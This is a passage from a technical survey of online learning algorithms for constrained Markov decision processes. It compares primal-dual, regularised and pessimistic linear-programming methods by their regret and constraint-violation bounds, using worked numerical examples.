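Knowing λ* is not enough to find π*. At λ* = 1.25 the two actions have equal value in the Lagrangian, so every policy maximises it, including the one that always plays the risky action. The planner always plays the risky action when λ is lower and the cautious action when λ is higher. The even mixture appears only as an average over many episodes.

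### Two algorithms

OptDual-CMDP starts with λ = 0 and does the following in every episode:

1. It computes optimistic rewards, optimistic costs and a confidence set for the transition probabilities, as OptCMDP does.
2. It finds the policy and the transition probabilities in this set that together give the highest planned reward minus λ times planned cost.
3. It replaces λ with max{0, λ + η · (planned cost − b)}, so the price rises when the plan is over the limit and falls when it is under.
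4. It plays the policy and adds the results to its data.

With one constraint, the step size η is Λ/(H√K), where Λ is an upper bound on λ* that the user must supply.

Suppose the learner knows everything about the running example, and let K = 10,000 and Λ = 2.5, so that η = 0.025. The learner plays the risky action for the first 250 episodes, exceeding the limit each time. Each play raises λ by 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005, so λ reaches 1.25. The learner then alternates between the two actions. Its signed violation stays at about 50, but its positive violation reaches 1,025 by the end of the run.

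More data would not help, because this learner has no estimation errors. The same problem affects any method that plays a deterministic policy in every episode. Such a method must play the risky action in at least about half of all episodes to have sublinear regret in the example, so its positive violation grows by at least about 0.1 per episode on average.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP needs even less computation per episode, because it improves its current policy slightly instead of finding the best policy for the current multiplier λ. For every state and action, it estimates the remaining reward Q_r and cost Q_c if the learner takes that action and then follows the current policy. It multiplies the action's probability by exp(α · (Q_r − λQ_c)), where α is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With exact estimates and the theorem's step size, the first update in the example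 would raise the risky action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.5004.

The method uses estimated transition probabilities with exploration bonuses, like OptCMDP-bonus, so its planned costs could fall far below zero. But unlike OptCMDP-bonus, it evaluates a given policy backwards from the last step, so it can truncate the values at each step. It raises any negative cost to zero, and the equivalent for rewards is to cap values at the number of steps left. Truncation brings the constant term in the regret bound back to about the size of OptCMDP's.

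It also projects λ onto the range from 0 to Λ after each update. Without this cap, λ could make Q_r − λQ_c large enough to destabilize the policy update. The cap must still be high enough to make unsafe actions unattractive, as the earlier example with a cap of 1 showed.

### Why the proof gives only a signed bound

The update of λ keeps a running account of planned violations. Let g_k be the planned cost in episode k minus b. For OptDual-CMDP, λ_(k+1) is at least λ_k + ηg_k. Adding this up over all episodes cancels the intermediate multipliers and leaves

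Σ g_k ≤ λ_(K+1)/η.

In the example, this is 1.25/0.025 = 50, which matches the signed violation. When costs and transitions are unknown, the true cost can exceed the planned cost, but the excess adds up to only Õ(H²√(SNAK)), as it did for OptCMDP. So if λ stays bounded, the signed violation is of order √K.

Efroni and colleagues' proof doesn't assume that λ stays bounded. It follows the squared distance between λ_k and any fixed price λ, and these distances also cancel when summed:

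Σ g_k · (λ − λ_k) ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηH²K/2,

apart from logarithmic factors. In OptDual-CMDP, the plan maximises the optimistic Lagrangian, so its planned reward is below V_r(π*) by at most −λ_k g_k. Substituting this gives

regret + λ · (signed violation) ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηH²K/2 + estimation errors.

Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret, and setting λ = Λ bounds the regret plus Λ times the violation. By duality, violating the constraint by a total of x can raise the reward by at most λ*x, so the regret is at least −λ*x. The violation is therefore at most the right-hand side of the second bound divided by Λ − λ*. The analysis of OptPrimalDual-CMDP has an extra term because its policy only approximately maximises the Lagrangian.

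This argument uses the same λ in every episode, so safe episodes contribute negative terms to the sum. Counting only unsafe episodes would require λ = Λ in those episodes and λ = 0 in the others, and the squared distances would then no longer cancel. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a multiplier method could bound positive violation. Müller and colleagues later showed that a modified multiplier method can.

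### The bounds, and a misleading symbol

The table gives both theorems for a single constraint, without logarithms or constant terms. As with OptCMDP, the printed versions omit the factor A, which is restored here.

| Method | Regret | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | H²√(SNAK) + ΛH√K | (1 + 1/Λ) · H²√(SNAK) |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | H²√(SNAK) + (1 + Λ)H²√K | (1 + 1/Λ) · H²√(SNAK) + H²√K |

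Efroni and colleagues write ρ where the table has Λ. Their ρ is V_r(π*) − V_r(π_s) divided by the Slater margin of π_s, not the margin itself. Confusing the two reverses how the bounds appear to depend on the margin. A small margin makes ρ large, which worsens the regret bound but not the violation bound. In the running example, the ratio is 1.25, so the factor 1 + 1/Λ is 1.8. Substituting the margin of 0.2 for Λ would wrongly give 6.

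The proof also has a gap. The lemma behind the violation bound requires Λ to be at least 2λ*, but the ratio is only guaranteed to be at least λ*. In the example the ratio equals λ*, so Λ − λ* is zero and the argument gives no bound. Doubling the ratio fixes this and changes only the constants, which is why the calculation above used 2.5.

For the ten-state environment from the previous section, with a Slater margin of 1, a safe choice is Λ = 2H/ρ = 20. After a million episodes, the regret expressions are 1.2 million for OptDual-CMDP and 3.1 million for OptPrimalDual-CMDP, compared with 1 million for OptCMDP. The first two methods need less computation than OptCMDP, but they have moderately larger regret bounds and lose the bound on positive violation.

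### A safety slack that shrinks over time

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm from Liu and colleagues, keeps signed violation below a constant for all K. It tightens the limit in episode k from b to b − ε_k, where ε_k shrinks at about the rate 1/√k. Its multiplier update is

λ_(k+1) = max{0, λ_k + planned cost + ε_k − b}.

The plan still uses optimistic costs, so only ε_k makes the learner cautious. In early episodes the tightened problem may have no feasible policy, but the learner can still plan because the Lagrangian always has a maximiser.

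Adding up the updates as before gives

signed violation ≤ estimation errors + λ_(K+1) − Σ ε_k.

The errors and the multiplier both grow at about the rate √K, and Liu and colleagues chose the slack to grow large enough to offset both. Let X = H²√(S³AK ln(K/δ′)), where δ′ is a small multiple of δ. The errors add up to at most about 8X and the slack to about 10X, which leaves about 2X to offset the multiplier. Once K is large enough, the right-hand side is negative.

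The learner must know the cost of a safe policy, or equivalently a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints, but it doesn't need to know the policy itself. If the known margin is the full Slater margin ρ, regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/ρ.

The tightening can make the problem infeasible for many episodes. In the running example with δ = 0.05, ε_k is still 0.30 at episode 10,000, which lowers the limit to 0.20, below the cost of either action. The tightened problem first becomes feasible after about 23,000 episodes. In the ten-state environment with a margin of 1, the constant that bounds the violation is about 500 million, ignoring logarithms and numerical factors. OptDual-CMDP's √K bound is smaller than this constant for the first 250 billion episodes.

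Liu and colleagues take the positive part only after summing violations across episodes, so safe episodes still cancel unsafe ones, and a bounded violation does not imply a bounded number of unsafe episodes. Like OptDual-CMDP, their algorithm plays a deterministic policy in every episode, so in the running example its positive violation grows linearly while its signed violation stays bounded.

### Learning without a model, and with changing rewards

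The methods so far estimate every transition probability. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduced Triple-Q, which stores only the tables Q_r and Q_c and a number Z that acts as the multiplier. At each step, it takes the action with the highest Q_r − (Z/K^0.2) · Q_c, then updates both tables from what it observes. In the ten-state environment, the two tables have 1,000 entries in total, compared with 5,000 for the transition probabilities alone.

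The tables take time to adjust to a new value of Z, so Triple-Q changes Z only once every K^0.6 episodes, or about 40 times in a run of K = 10,000 episodes. Changing Z more often would leave the learner acting on outdated values, and changing it less often would slow the search for the right Z. The resulting regret is of order H⁴√(SA)K^0.8/ρ. At K = 10,000, K^0.8 is about 1,600, compared with 100 for √K.

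Wei and colleagues use "zero constraint violation" to mean that the signed sum is at most zero at the end of the run. A safety slack makes this possible, as in OptPess-PrimalDual. The theorem doesn't require the learner to know ρ, but it applies only when K is very large. With its stated constants, even the two-action example would need nearly 10⁴¹ episodes.

Multipliers also work when rewards change arbitrarily but costs come from a fixed distribution. *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty for moving far from the previous episode's occupancy measure, so that a single misleading episode can't change the policy completely. The paper counts the states at each step separately. Converted to S states per step, its bounds on regret and signed violation are both of order H²S√(AK). This matches OptCMDP's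 rate when every state is reachable from every other in one step. However, the learner sees all losses and costs after each episode, including those for actions it didn't take. The proof replaces Slater's condition with a weaker requirement that the optimal multipliers stay bounded over stretches of √K episodes.

### Continuing problems without episodes

Some systems never reset. A wireless transmitter, for example, may have to minimise its average power use while keeping average delay below a limit. In such problems the objective and constraint are long-run averages, so b and ρ are amounts per step. Regret and violation are sums over T steps of the rewards and costs that actually occur, and violation is again signed. Learning is harder because a bad move can have effects long afterwards. The bounds therefore depend on the span, which is the difference in total reward between starting in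 the best state and starting in the worst.

The easiest case is an ergodic environment, in which every policy keeps returning to every state. For this case, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) combines small policy updates with a capped multiplier and a cost slack. The resulting regret is of order √T, and the violation is constant in T. In the more general weakly communicating case, the learner can travel between any two states, except those it eventually leaves for good, but a poor policy may confine it to a few states. The paper's efficient algorithm for this case achieves only order T^(2/3) for both regret and violation. Adding limits on the span improves both to √T, but it makes the planning problem non-convex, and nobody knows how to solve that problem efficiently.

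*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) explains why an ordinary multiplier method also gets a bound no better than T^(2/3). The method divides the run into T/H blocks of H steps and updates λ once per block. A block can exceed its budget by up to H, so the squared-distance argument gives an error of order H√(T/H) = √(HT). Treating each block as a separate problem adds a roughly constant error per block, or T/H in total. The two errors balance at H = T^(1/3), where both are T^(2/3). At T = 1,000,000 that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

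Their solution removes the separately updated multiplier and makes the cumulative overrun z part of the state. An increase in a penalty Φ(z) lowers that step's reward by the same amount, and a decrease raises it. The slope of Φ serves as the multiplier. It is zero while the learner is within budget, rises linearly to 2/ρ at an overrun of √T, and stays there. With ρ = 0.2 and T = 1,000,000, the slope is 5 at an overrun of 500 and 10 from 1,000 upwards. The planner can therefore account for how exceeding the budget now will change the slope later, whereas an ordinary multiplier changes the reward function after each plan.

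The intermediate values of Φ cancel over the run, so total reward falls by exactly the final value of Φ. The multiplier is capped at twice the upper bound 1/ρ on λ*, so the proof can again divide by the positive difference between the cap and λ*. Regret and signed violation are both of order √T. This is the first efficient algorithm to achieve that rate with high probability in weakly communicating environments with finitely many states.

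The theorem assumes that the learner knows the reward and cost functions, the Slater margin and the spans under the optimal policy, so only the transitions are unknown. "Efficient" means polynomial running time, about S²A · T^(5/2) operations, or 5 × 10¹⁷ for ten states, five actions and a million steps.

Yu and colleagues also tested the algorithm for 32,000 steps in an environment with eight states. Its regret and violation both grew sublinearly and were lower than those of an earlier multiplier method. The efficient linear-programming method from Chen and colleagues earned more reward than the best feasible policy, but only because its violation grew linearly. Its linear program allows a fixed overrun in every block, and the blocks were only seven steps long.

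## Preventing violations from cancelling in primal-dual methods

OptDual-CMDP's alternation between the two actions can easily be traced by hand in the running example when every reward and cost is known, the step size is η = 1 and the multiplier starts at λ = 1. In each episode, the learner plays whichever action is better at the current λ, then raises λ by 0.2 if that action was risky or lowers it by 0.2 if it was cautious.

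| Episode | λ | Value of cautious action | Value of risky action | Action played | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Risky | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Risky | +0.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | Cautious | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Risky | +0.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | Cautious | −0.2 |

From then on, λ jumps back and forth across 1.25 and the two actions alternate, as they did in the previous section with a much smaller step.

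OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes the probability p of the risky action gradually, which turns the jumps into slow cycles. While λ is below 1.25, p rises. When λ reaches 1.25, p is already above 0.5, so the cost is still over the limit and λ keeps rising. Then p falls and overshoots below 0.5. With both step sizes at 0.1, a cycle near the balance point takes about 314 episodes, and each cycle is about 6% wider than the one before. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows similar oscillations for a standard primal-dual method on a constrained bandit with two actions.

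### A penalty that grows with the excess

In the plain Lagrangian, the price per unit of cost is the same whether the policy is slightly or far over the limit. The augmented Lagrangian makes the price rise with the policy's own excess. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use it in an algorithm called OptAug-CMDP, which chooses the policy that maximises

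V_r(π) − [λ + η(V_c(π) − b)]₊² / (2η),

and then sets λ to the bracket's value. In the example, with λ = 1 and η = 1 as before, the first episode is again fully risky and λ rises to 1.2. In the second episode the best choice is p = 0.625, because beyond that point the rising price outweighs the extra reward. This policy is 0.05 over the limit, so λ becomes exactly 1.25. From the third episode on, the only maximiser is p = 0.5, and both p and λ stay where they are.

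With unknown costs and transitions, OptAug-CMDP achieves strong regret and positive violation of order H²√(SNAK), apart from terms that don't grow with K. It needs a known safe policy, strictly below the limit, and a known lower bound on that policy's margin d. It plays only this policy during an initial pre-training phase. The proof requires the safe policy to stay within the limit in every later optimistic model. Without pre-training, it might exceed the limit in some of these models, because the planner picks transition probabilities that suit its own policy.

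For the ten-state environment with d = 1, pre-training takes about 4 million episodes to preserve half the margin in the optimistic models, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each planning step also takes a lot of computation, because the squared penalty rules out both backward induction and linear programming. The algorithm instead solves a long series of ordinary planning problems and averages the answers. At the accuracy the theorem uses, the hundredth episode after pre-training requires solving about 5 × 10¹³ of these problems. A user who knows a safe policy and its margin can also get zero violation with the methods in the next section, so there is little reason to accept this method's √K violation.

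### Switching the penalty on and off

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CPD-PO, which needs no safe policy. After each episode, the algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of the cost of the policy it just played. It sets λ to (H + 1)/ρ for that episode if the estimate is over the limit and to 0 otherwise, rather than searching for λ*.

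In the example, the high value is 2/0.2 = 10. A policy's penalised reward then rises by 0.5 per unit of p up to p = 0.5 and falls by 3.5 per unit after that, so it peaks at π*. The penalty changes with the policy played, so the policy learner must handle rewards that change arbitrarily. Stradi and colleagues use an existing algorithm that does this, updating each state separately and without occupancy measures.

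This choice of λ stops the cancellation because no episode's penalised reward can exceed the reward of π*:

- A safe episode has no penalty, and a safe policy can't earn more than π*.
- An episode that is over the limit by x gains at most 1.25x in reward but pays 10x, so it falls short of π* by at least 8.75x.

The policy learner's regret in penalised reward is therefore a sum of nonnegative terms, apart from estimation errors, and is at least 8.75 times the positive violation. An ordinary √K bound on that regret is enough to bound the positive violation too.

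In this report's notation, with one constraint, the leading terms of CPD-PO's bounds are H⁴S√(AK)/ρ for strong regret and H⁴S√(AK) for positive violation. The rate in K matches the linear program's, but the other factors are much larger. In the ten-state environment, the violation bound falls below the trivial maximum HK after about 500 million episodes, compared with about 79,000 for OptCMDP. CPD-PO also needs ρ as an input, and its theorems don't show that the policies converge.

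### A multiplier that never falls

The multiplier in OMDPD (Optimistic Mirror Descent Primal-Dual) can only increase. In *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) define λ as the total positive excess so far, so a cautious episode cannot cancel the violation from an unsafe one. The weight on the cost is proportional to exp(βλ), with β of order 1/√K. The learner updates its occupancy measure by mirror descent, a form of gradient step, and uses the latest gradient as a forecast of the next one.

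Leaving out constants and estimation errors, the proof arrives at

exp(βλ) + regret ≤ √K + β√K · exp(βλ).

If β√K is at most 1/2, the last term is at most half of the first, so the regret is at most √K. Since the regret is also at least −HK, exp(βλ) is at most a small multiple of HK, and taking logarithms shows that λ is at most of order √K · ln K. This bounds the positive violation without Slater's condition. The bounds also hold for costs that change arbitrarily, if the comparator is safe in every episode and the learner sees the full cost table after each one.

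OMDPD is less attractive than its rate suggests, for two reasons. First, the paper calls its regret strong but defines it as signed regret. With fixed costs and ρ > 0, the inequality from the section on counting violations turns the result into a √K bound on strong regret, with an extra factor of up to H/ρ. Second, OMDPD works with occupancy measures, so it solves convex programs in every episode, which removes the usual reason for choosing a multiplier method over linear programming.

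### Damping the cycles

Regularisation stops the cycling itself. In *Truly No-Regret Learning*, Müller and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian, each weighted by a small number τ: the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and λ²/2. The updates become

new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−ητ) · exp(η · (Q_r − λQ_c)) and new λ = (1 − ητ)λ + η(V_c − b),

with λ kept between 0 and a cap. Both updates pull towards a neutral point, the even mixture for the policy and zero for λ, and this works like friction on a pendulum. In the example, with η = 0.1:

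| τ | Change in the swing per cycle | p where the learner settles | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows by 6% | never settles | – |
| 0.01 | shrinks by 22% | 0.531 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | shrinks by 97% | 0.745 | 0.098 |

The last column shows the drawback of friction. In every episode λ loses a fraction ητ of its value, so it can hold steady only if an excess of τλ persists. With a larger τ, the swings therefore stop sooner, but the method settles on a worse policy.

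Müller and colleagues measure progress by the distance from the current policy and multiplier to the regularised solution. This distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per episode, apart from errors due to the finite step size and the unknown environment. Because the bound applies to each episode's policy, summing only the positive parts of the violations does not weaken it, as with OptCMDP. This was the first method with multiplier updates that take little computation to achieve sublinear strong regret and positive violation.

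The rate is slow because τ has to be small for low bias but large for fast damping. With the theorem's settings, the error per episode is of order K^(−1/14), which adds up to order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, over K episodes. Ignoring constants, K^(−1/14) is 0.52 at K = 10,000 and 0.37 at K = 1,000,000, both above 0.2, the most by which any policy in the example can exceed the limit.

The regularised primal-dual method performs much better in simulation than its theory guarantees. In a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps, the plain method kept violating the constraint, while the regularised one settled. A larger step size made the plain method oscillate faster but did not shrink the oscillations. The plain method did better on the signed measures, which allow violations to cancel. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings by hand because the benefit would have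 taken many episodes to appear with the theoretical settings.

Later work has improved the rates. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, reduce the number of episodes needed for a final policy within ε of optimal from order ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻⁶. Ignoring constants, this is a reduction from 10¹⁴ episodes to a million at ε = 0.1. For a known environment without a fixed horizon, Lu and colleagues' method needs about ε^(−3.5) policy updates, or roughly 3,000 at ε = 0.1, if the learner starts from an accurate solution for the first multiplier.

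### Convergence at every accuracy

Violations can continue forever even under a sublinear bound on positive violation. A learner that plays the risky action only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16, ... has a positive violation of 0.2√K, yet it still plays that action in episode 1,000,000. Another common guarantee, PAC (probably approximately correct), only requires the algorithm to find a policy within ε of the target, where ε is fixed in advance. An algorithm that stops improving once it meets this requirement may keep an error of ε/2 forever.

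*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger property for CMDPs, called uniform-PAC. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ε > 0 at once, the number of episodes whose reward shortfall or excess cost exceeds ε is at most a polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem. The errors must then converge to zero, because otherwise they would exceed some ε in infinitely many episodes.

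A uniform-PAC guarantee also implies a regret bound. If at most C/ε⁷ episodes have an error above ε, then the j-th largest error is at most (C/j)^(1/7). Summing over j = 1, …, K gives a bound of order C^(1/7) · K^(6/7). UOpt-RPGPD, Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, achieves this rate for both strong regret and positive violation.

UOpt-RPGPD shrinks the regularised method's friction τ as k^(−1/7) and its step size as k^(−11/14), so the bias disappears over time. It also replaces ln K with ln ln n in the confidence radius, so the user doesn't have to fix the number of episodes beforehand. In an experiment with 30 states, the version with fixed τ and step size converged to a biased policy, and the version without regularisation failed to converge.

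The theoretical constants are very large. The number of bad episodes grows with H²⁵, and in the ten-state environment with ρ = 1, the regret bound falls below HK only after about 10²⁶ episodes.

### FlexDOME

A regularised learner settles slightly above the limit, so the natural remedy is to give it a slightly lower limit. In the example with τ = 0.1, tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.375 moves the settling point from p = 0.745 to exactly 0.5. FlexDOME, the method for which Zuo and colleagues prove a near-constant bound on positive violation, combines regularisation with a safety margin ε_t, and both shrink as the episode number t grows.

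#### Why the total margin is not enough

OptPess-PrimalDual already used a shrinking margin, but its proof only compares the sum of all margins with the sum of all errors. Suppose the learner from the first table aims for a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.5. It then plays the risky action in a quarter of the episodes. Over 1,000 episodes its signed violation is −100, but its positive violation is 250 × 0.2 = 50 and keeps growing. A margin of 0.1 can't prevent this because the risky action costs 0.3 more than the tightened limit.

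The margin has to be at least as large as the error in the same episode. FlexDOME's analysis bounds the excess in episode t by

[H^(3/2) · √(2Φ_t) + (4H/ρ)τ_t − ε_t]₊,

where Φ_t is the squared distance to the solution of the regularised and tightened problem, with the policy part measured by relative entropy. If the margin shrinks more slowly than the other two terms, or at the same rate with a large enough constant, the expression is positive in only finitely many episodes. For example, an error of 2t^(−1/3) is larger than a margin of t^(−1/6) until episode 64 and never again. The total violation then stops growing.

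#### Where the exponents come from

FlexDOME uses a step size of t^(−5/6) and friction τ_t = t^(−1/6). Their product is 1/t, so by episode t an error made in episode j has only about j/t of its original weight in Φ_t. Four sources of error remain:

| Source | Size in episode t |
|---|---|
| Starting point | t^(−1/2) |
| Finite step size | t^(−1/3) |
| Unknown rewards, costs and transitions | t^(−1/6) |
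| Bias from regularisation | t^(−1/6) |

The last two explain the choice of 1/6. If τ_t = t^(−a), the bias shrinks as t^(−a). Φ_t contains estimation errors of order t^(−1/2) divided by τ_t, which shrink as t^(−1/4 + a/2) after the square root. A larger τ_t reduces the estimation part but increases the bias, and the two shrink at the same rate when a = 1/6.

The margin therefore also shrinks as t^(−1/6), with an additional logarithmic factor. Aiming ε_t below the limit reduces the reward by up to (H/ρ)ε_t per episode. Summing t^(−1/6) over K episodes gives strong regret of order K^(5/6), while positive violation is constant up to logarithms. Zuo and colleagues note that adjusting the decay rates alone can't reduce the regret to √K.

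#### The constant and the final policy

The constant in the violation bound is very large because the argument only begins once the margin is below ρ/2, and the proof allows the maximum violation of H in every earlier episode. In the running example with δ = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 48 at episode 10,000, although costs lie between 0 and 1. The margin falls below 0.1 only after about 10²¹ episodes. An actual run would look safer than the bound suggests, because a margin of 48 would drive λ to its cap and the learner would play the cautious action almost all the time, losing about 0.25 per episode.

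FlexDOME also has a last-iterate guarantee, which applies to the most recent policy itself. Once the margin covers the errors, that policy's reward is within order ε of the best and its violation is exactly zero, whereas earlier last-iterate guarantees allowed a violation of ε. Zuo and colleagues' theorem gives the number of episodes as order ε⁻⁴ · ln(1/ε), which seems too low for an unknown environment. In their own analysis, the estimation error shrinks as t^(−1/6), so it takes about ε⁻⁶ episodes to reach ε, the same order as in Tran and colleagues' result.

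### Comparison with linear programming

The table shows each bound's dependence on K without constants or logarithms. OptCMDP's bounds are from 2020, before any of the others.

| Method | Strong regret | Positive violation | Does the latest policy converge? | Needed beforehand | Work per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | √K | Not guaranteed | Nothing | Linear program |
| OptAug-CMDP | √K | √K | Not guaranteed | Safe policy, bound on d | Many planning problems |
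| CPD-PO | √K | √K | Not guaranteed | ρ | Policy evaluation |
| OMDPD | √K if ρ > 0 | √K | Not guaranteed | Nothing | Convex programs |
| Regularised primal-dual | K^(13/14) | K^(13/14) | Up to an error set by K | ρ | Policy evaluation |
| UOpt-RPGPD | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | Yes | ρ | Policy evaluation |
| FlexDOME | K^(5/6) | Constant | Yes | ρ | Policy evaluation |

For the entries marked ρ, a positive lower bound is generally enough. At K = 10,000, √K is 100, K^(5/6) is about 2,150, K^(6/7) is about 2,700, and K^(13/14) is about 5,200.

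On guarantees alone, OptCMDP is the best choice for a small environment with fixed costs, unless the user needs violation to stop growing. It has the √K rate on both strong measures, has much smaller constants than CPD-PO, and doesn't need a margin. The multiplier methods need less computation per episode. In the 1,000-state environment from the section on linear programming, with two possible next states per action, evaluating a policy takes about 100,000 multiplications, which these methods do a few times per episode. The linear programs for that environment have at least 50,000 variables. Policy updates also carry over to neural networks, which have no table of occupancy measures to optimise, although these theorems cover only the tabular case.

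Last-iterate convergence also gives the user a final policy to deploy. Without it, the usual guarantee is for a mixture that draws one of the K past policies at random. Lu and colleagues object that the user must store all of them, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the policy drawn may be far over the limit. In the 1,000-state environment, storing 10,000 policies takes 500 million numbers. In small environments, the user can avoid the mixture by averaging the occupancy measures and converting the result into one policy, or by solving the linear program once more with the final estimates. Neither is practical with a neural network, and people usually deploy the latest policy.

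## Satisfying the constraint in every episode from a known safe policy

A user who already has a safe policy doesn't have to accept the early violations of OptCMDP or FlexDOME. In a bandit, the learner could stay safe by planning with pessimistic cost estimates and falling back on the safe policy. When episodes have several steps, the learner must also allow for errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose an action has no immediate cost but sometimes leads to a state where each of the nine remaining steps costs 1. If the learner estimates the probability of this at 0.1, give or take 0.1, the action's estimated expected cost is 0.9, but the true value could be as high as 1.8. Algorithms with zero violation differ mainly in how much they add to the costs to cover such errors, and in how they use the safe policy while the errors are large.

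### Baseline first, then a pessimistic plan

Liu and colleagues proved that a learner can combine zero violation with regret of order √K even when the transitions are unknown. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a baseline policy and its expected cost β. Before every episode it does the following:

1. It computes average rewards, average costs and transition frequencies from earlier episodes. The confidence radius after n visits is u = √(Z/n), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
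2. It raises every cost estimate by (1 + SH)u. One radius covers the error in the cost itself. The other SH radii cover the transitions, because each of up to S next-state probabilities may be wrong by u, and each can change the remaining cost by up to H.
3. It calculates the baseline's expected cost at these raised values. If the result is (b + β)/2 or more, it plays the baseline.
4. Otherwise, it considers all policies whose expected cost at the raised values is at most b, and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward.

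The last step is a linear program with SAH variables. The reward bonus is (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/d) times the radius, which extends the enlarged bonus for bandits to multiple steps.

If the confidence intervals hold, a policy's true cost is at most its cost at the raised values, so every episode is safe. The test in step 3 requires the baseline to keep half its margin at the raised values, because without some margin the learner could not add any untested action to its plan.

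This test can take a long time to pass. In the running example with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Z is 15.7, and the baseline passes once 0.3 + 2√(15.7/n) is below 0.4. That takes about 6,270 episodes, although the learner knew from the start that the baseline costs 0.3. Even then, the first plan can choose the risky action with a probability of at most 1.3%, because the formula gives an untried action a cost of 7.9. Capping this value at 1, the highest possible cost, would raise the probability to 17%.

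In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and observed the same problem. One of their test environments has three states in a circle, six steps and a limit of 3, and they chose a baseline with a cost of 0.6. OptPess-LP played the baseline for so long that its regret grew linearly for much of the run. By Liu and colleagues' formulas, with δ = 0.05 and a million episodes, the baseline phase in this environment lasts at least 219,000 episodes.

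### Smaller penalties for unknown transitions

Bura and colleagues' own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), follows the baseline policy for a preset number of episodes. It then keeps the raised costs and the reward bonus but also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set, as OptCMDP does. This requires the larger, extended linear program.

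The cost estimate stays pessimistic even when favourable transitions are chosen, because the cost penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the chosen transitions and the true ones. A policy whose penalised cost is at most b under the chosen transitions therefore has a true cost of at most b.

Bura and colleagues attribute DOPE's faster learning in simulations to its double optimism. DOPE's regret switched from linear to √K growth much earlier than OptPess-LP's, and neither algorithm exceeded the constraint limit. Less conservative baselines lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

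DOPE's regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S because DOPE uses smaller radii. OptPess-LP uses a radius of order 1/√n for each of S next states, and these add up to S/√n. DOPE, like OptCMDP, uses smaller radii for less likely next states, and these add up to about √(S/n).

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the regret bound by a further factor of √H with an algorithm called DOPE+. The earlier analyses assume that a wrong transition can change the remaining cost by up to H at every step. DOPE+ instead uses the variance of the remaining cost over the possible next states. This variance can be of order H² at a single step, but Yu and colleagues prove that its expected sum over the H steps of an episode is at most 2H², whereas bounding each step separately would give a sum of order H³. The sum is smaller because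 the variances at each step are parts of the variance of the episode's total cost, which is at most H² since the total cost lies between 0 and H. Taking square roots turns this reduction by a factor of H into one of √H.

The table compares the three algorithms, leaving out logarithms and numerical constants. The figures are for the ten-state environment with A = 5, H = 10 and d = 1.

| Algorithm | Episodes on the baseline | Growing term in the regret bound | Baseline episodes, ten states | Growing term after a billion episodes |
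|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A/d² | H³√(S³AK)/d | 50 million | 2.2 billion |
| DOPE | H⁴S²A/d² | H³S√(AK)/d | 5 million | 710 million |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A/d² | H^2.5 · S√(AK)/d | 500,000 | 220 million |

The term that grows with the number of episodes is ten times as large for OptPess-LP as for DOPE+, but the full bounds differ by less because both also contain a constant term of H⁵S³A/d², which is 500 million here. After a billion episodes, the full bounds are 2.7 billion for OptPess-LP and 720 million for DOPE+.

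The numerical constants matter too. To cover transition errors, DOPE multiplies the combined transition radius by 2H, while DOPE+ multiplies it by 8√H and adds further terms. Since 8√H is smaller than 2H only when H is above 16, the DOPE+ penalty is larger in the ten-state environment. The DOPE+ experiments, covered in a later section, used H = 30.

Yu and colleagues also found a small flaw in DOPE. Its proof assumes that the penalties never increase, so that once the baseline meets the limit at the penalised costs, it always will. But a penalty can rise when the learner first reaches a next state, because the estimated probability of that state jumps from zero. They fix this by replacing the sum of the radii with an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits, which leaves the order of the regret bound unchanged.

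These methods keep separate estimates for every state. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) obtains zero violation and √K regret for a class of environments with too many states to estimate each one separately.

### Mixing the baseline into an optimistic plan

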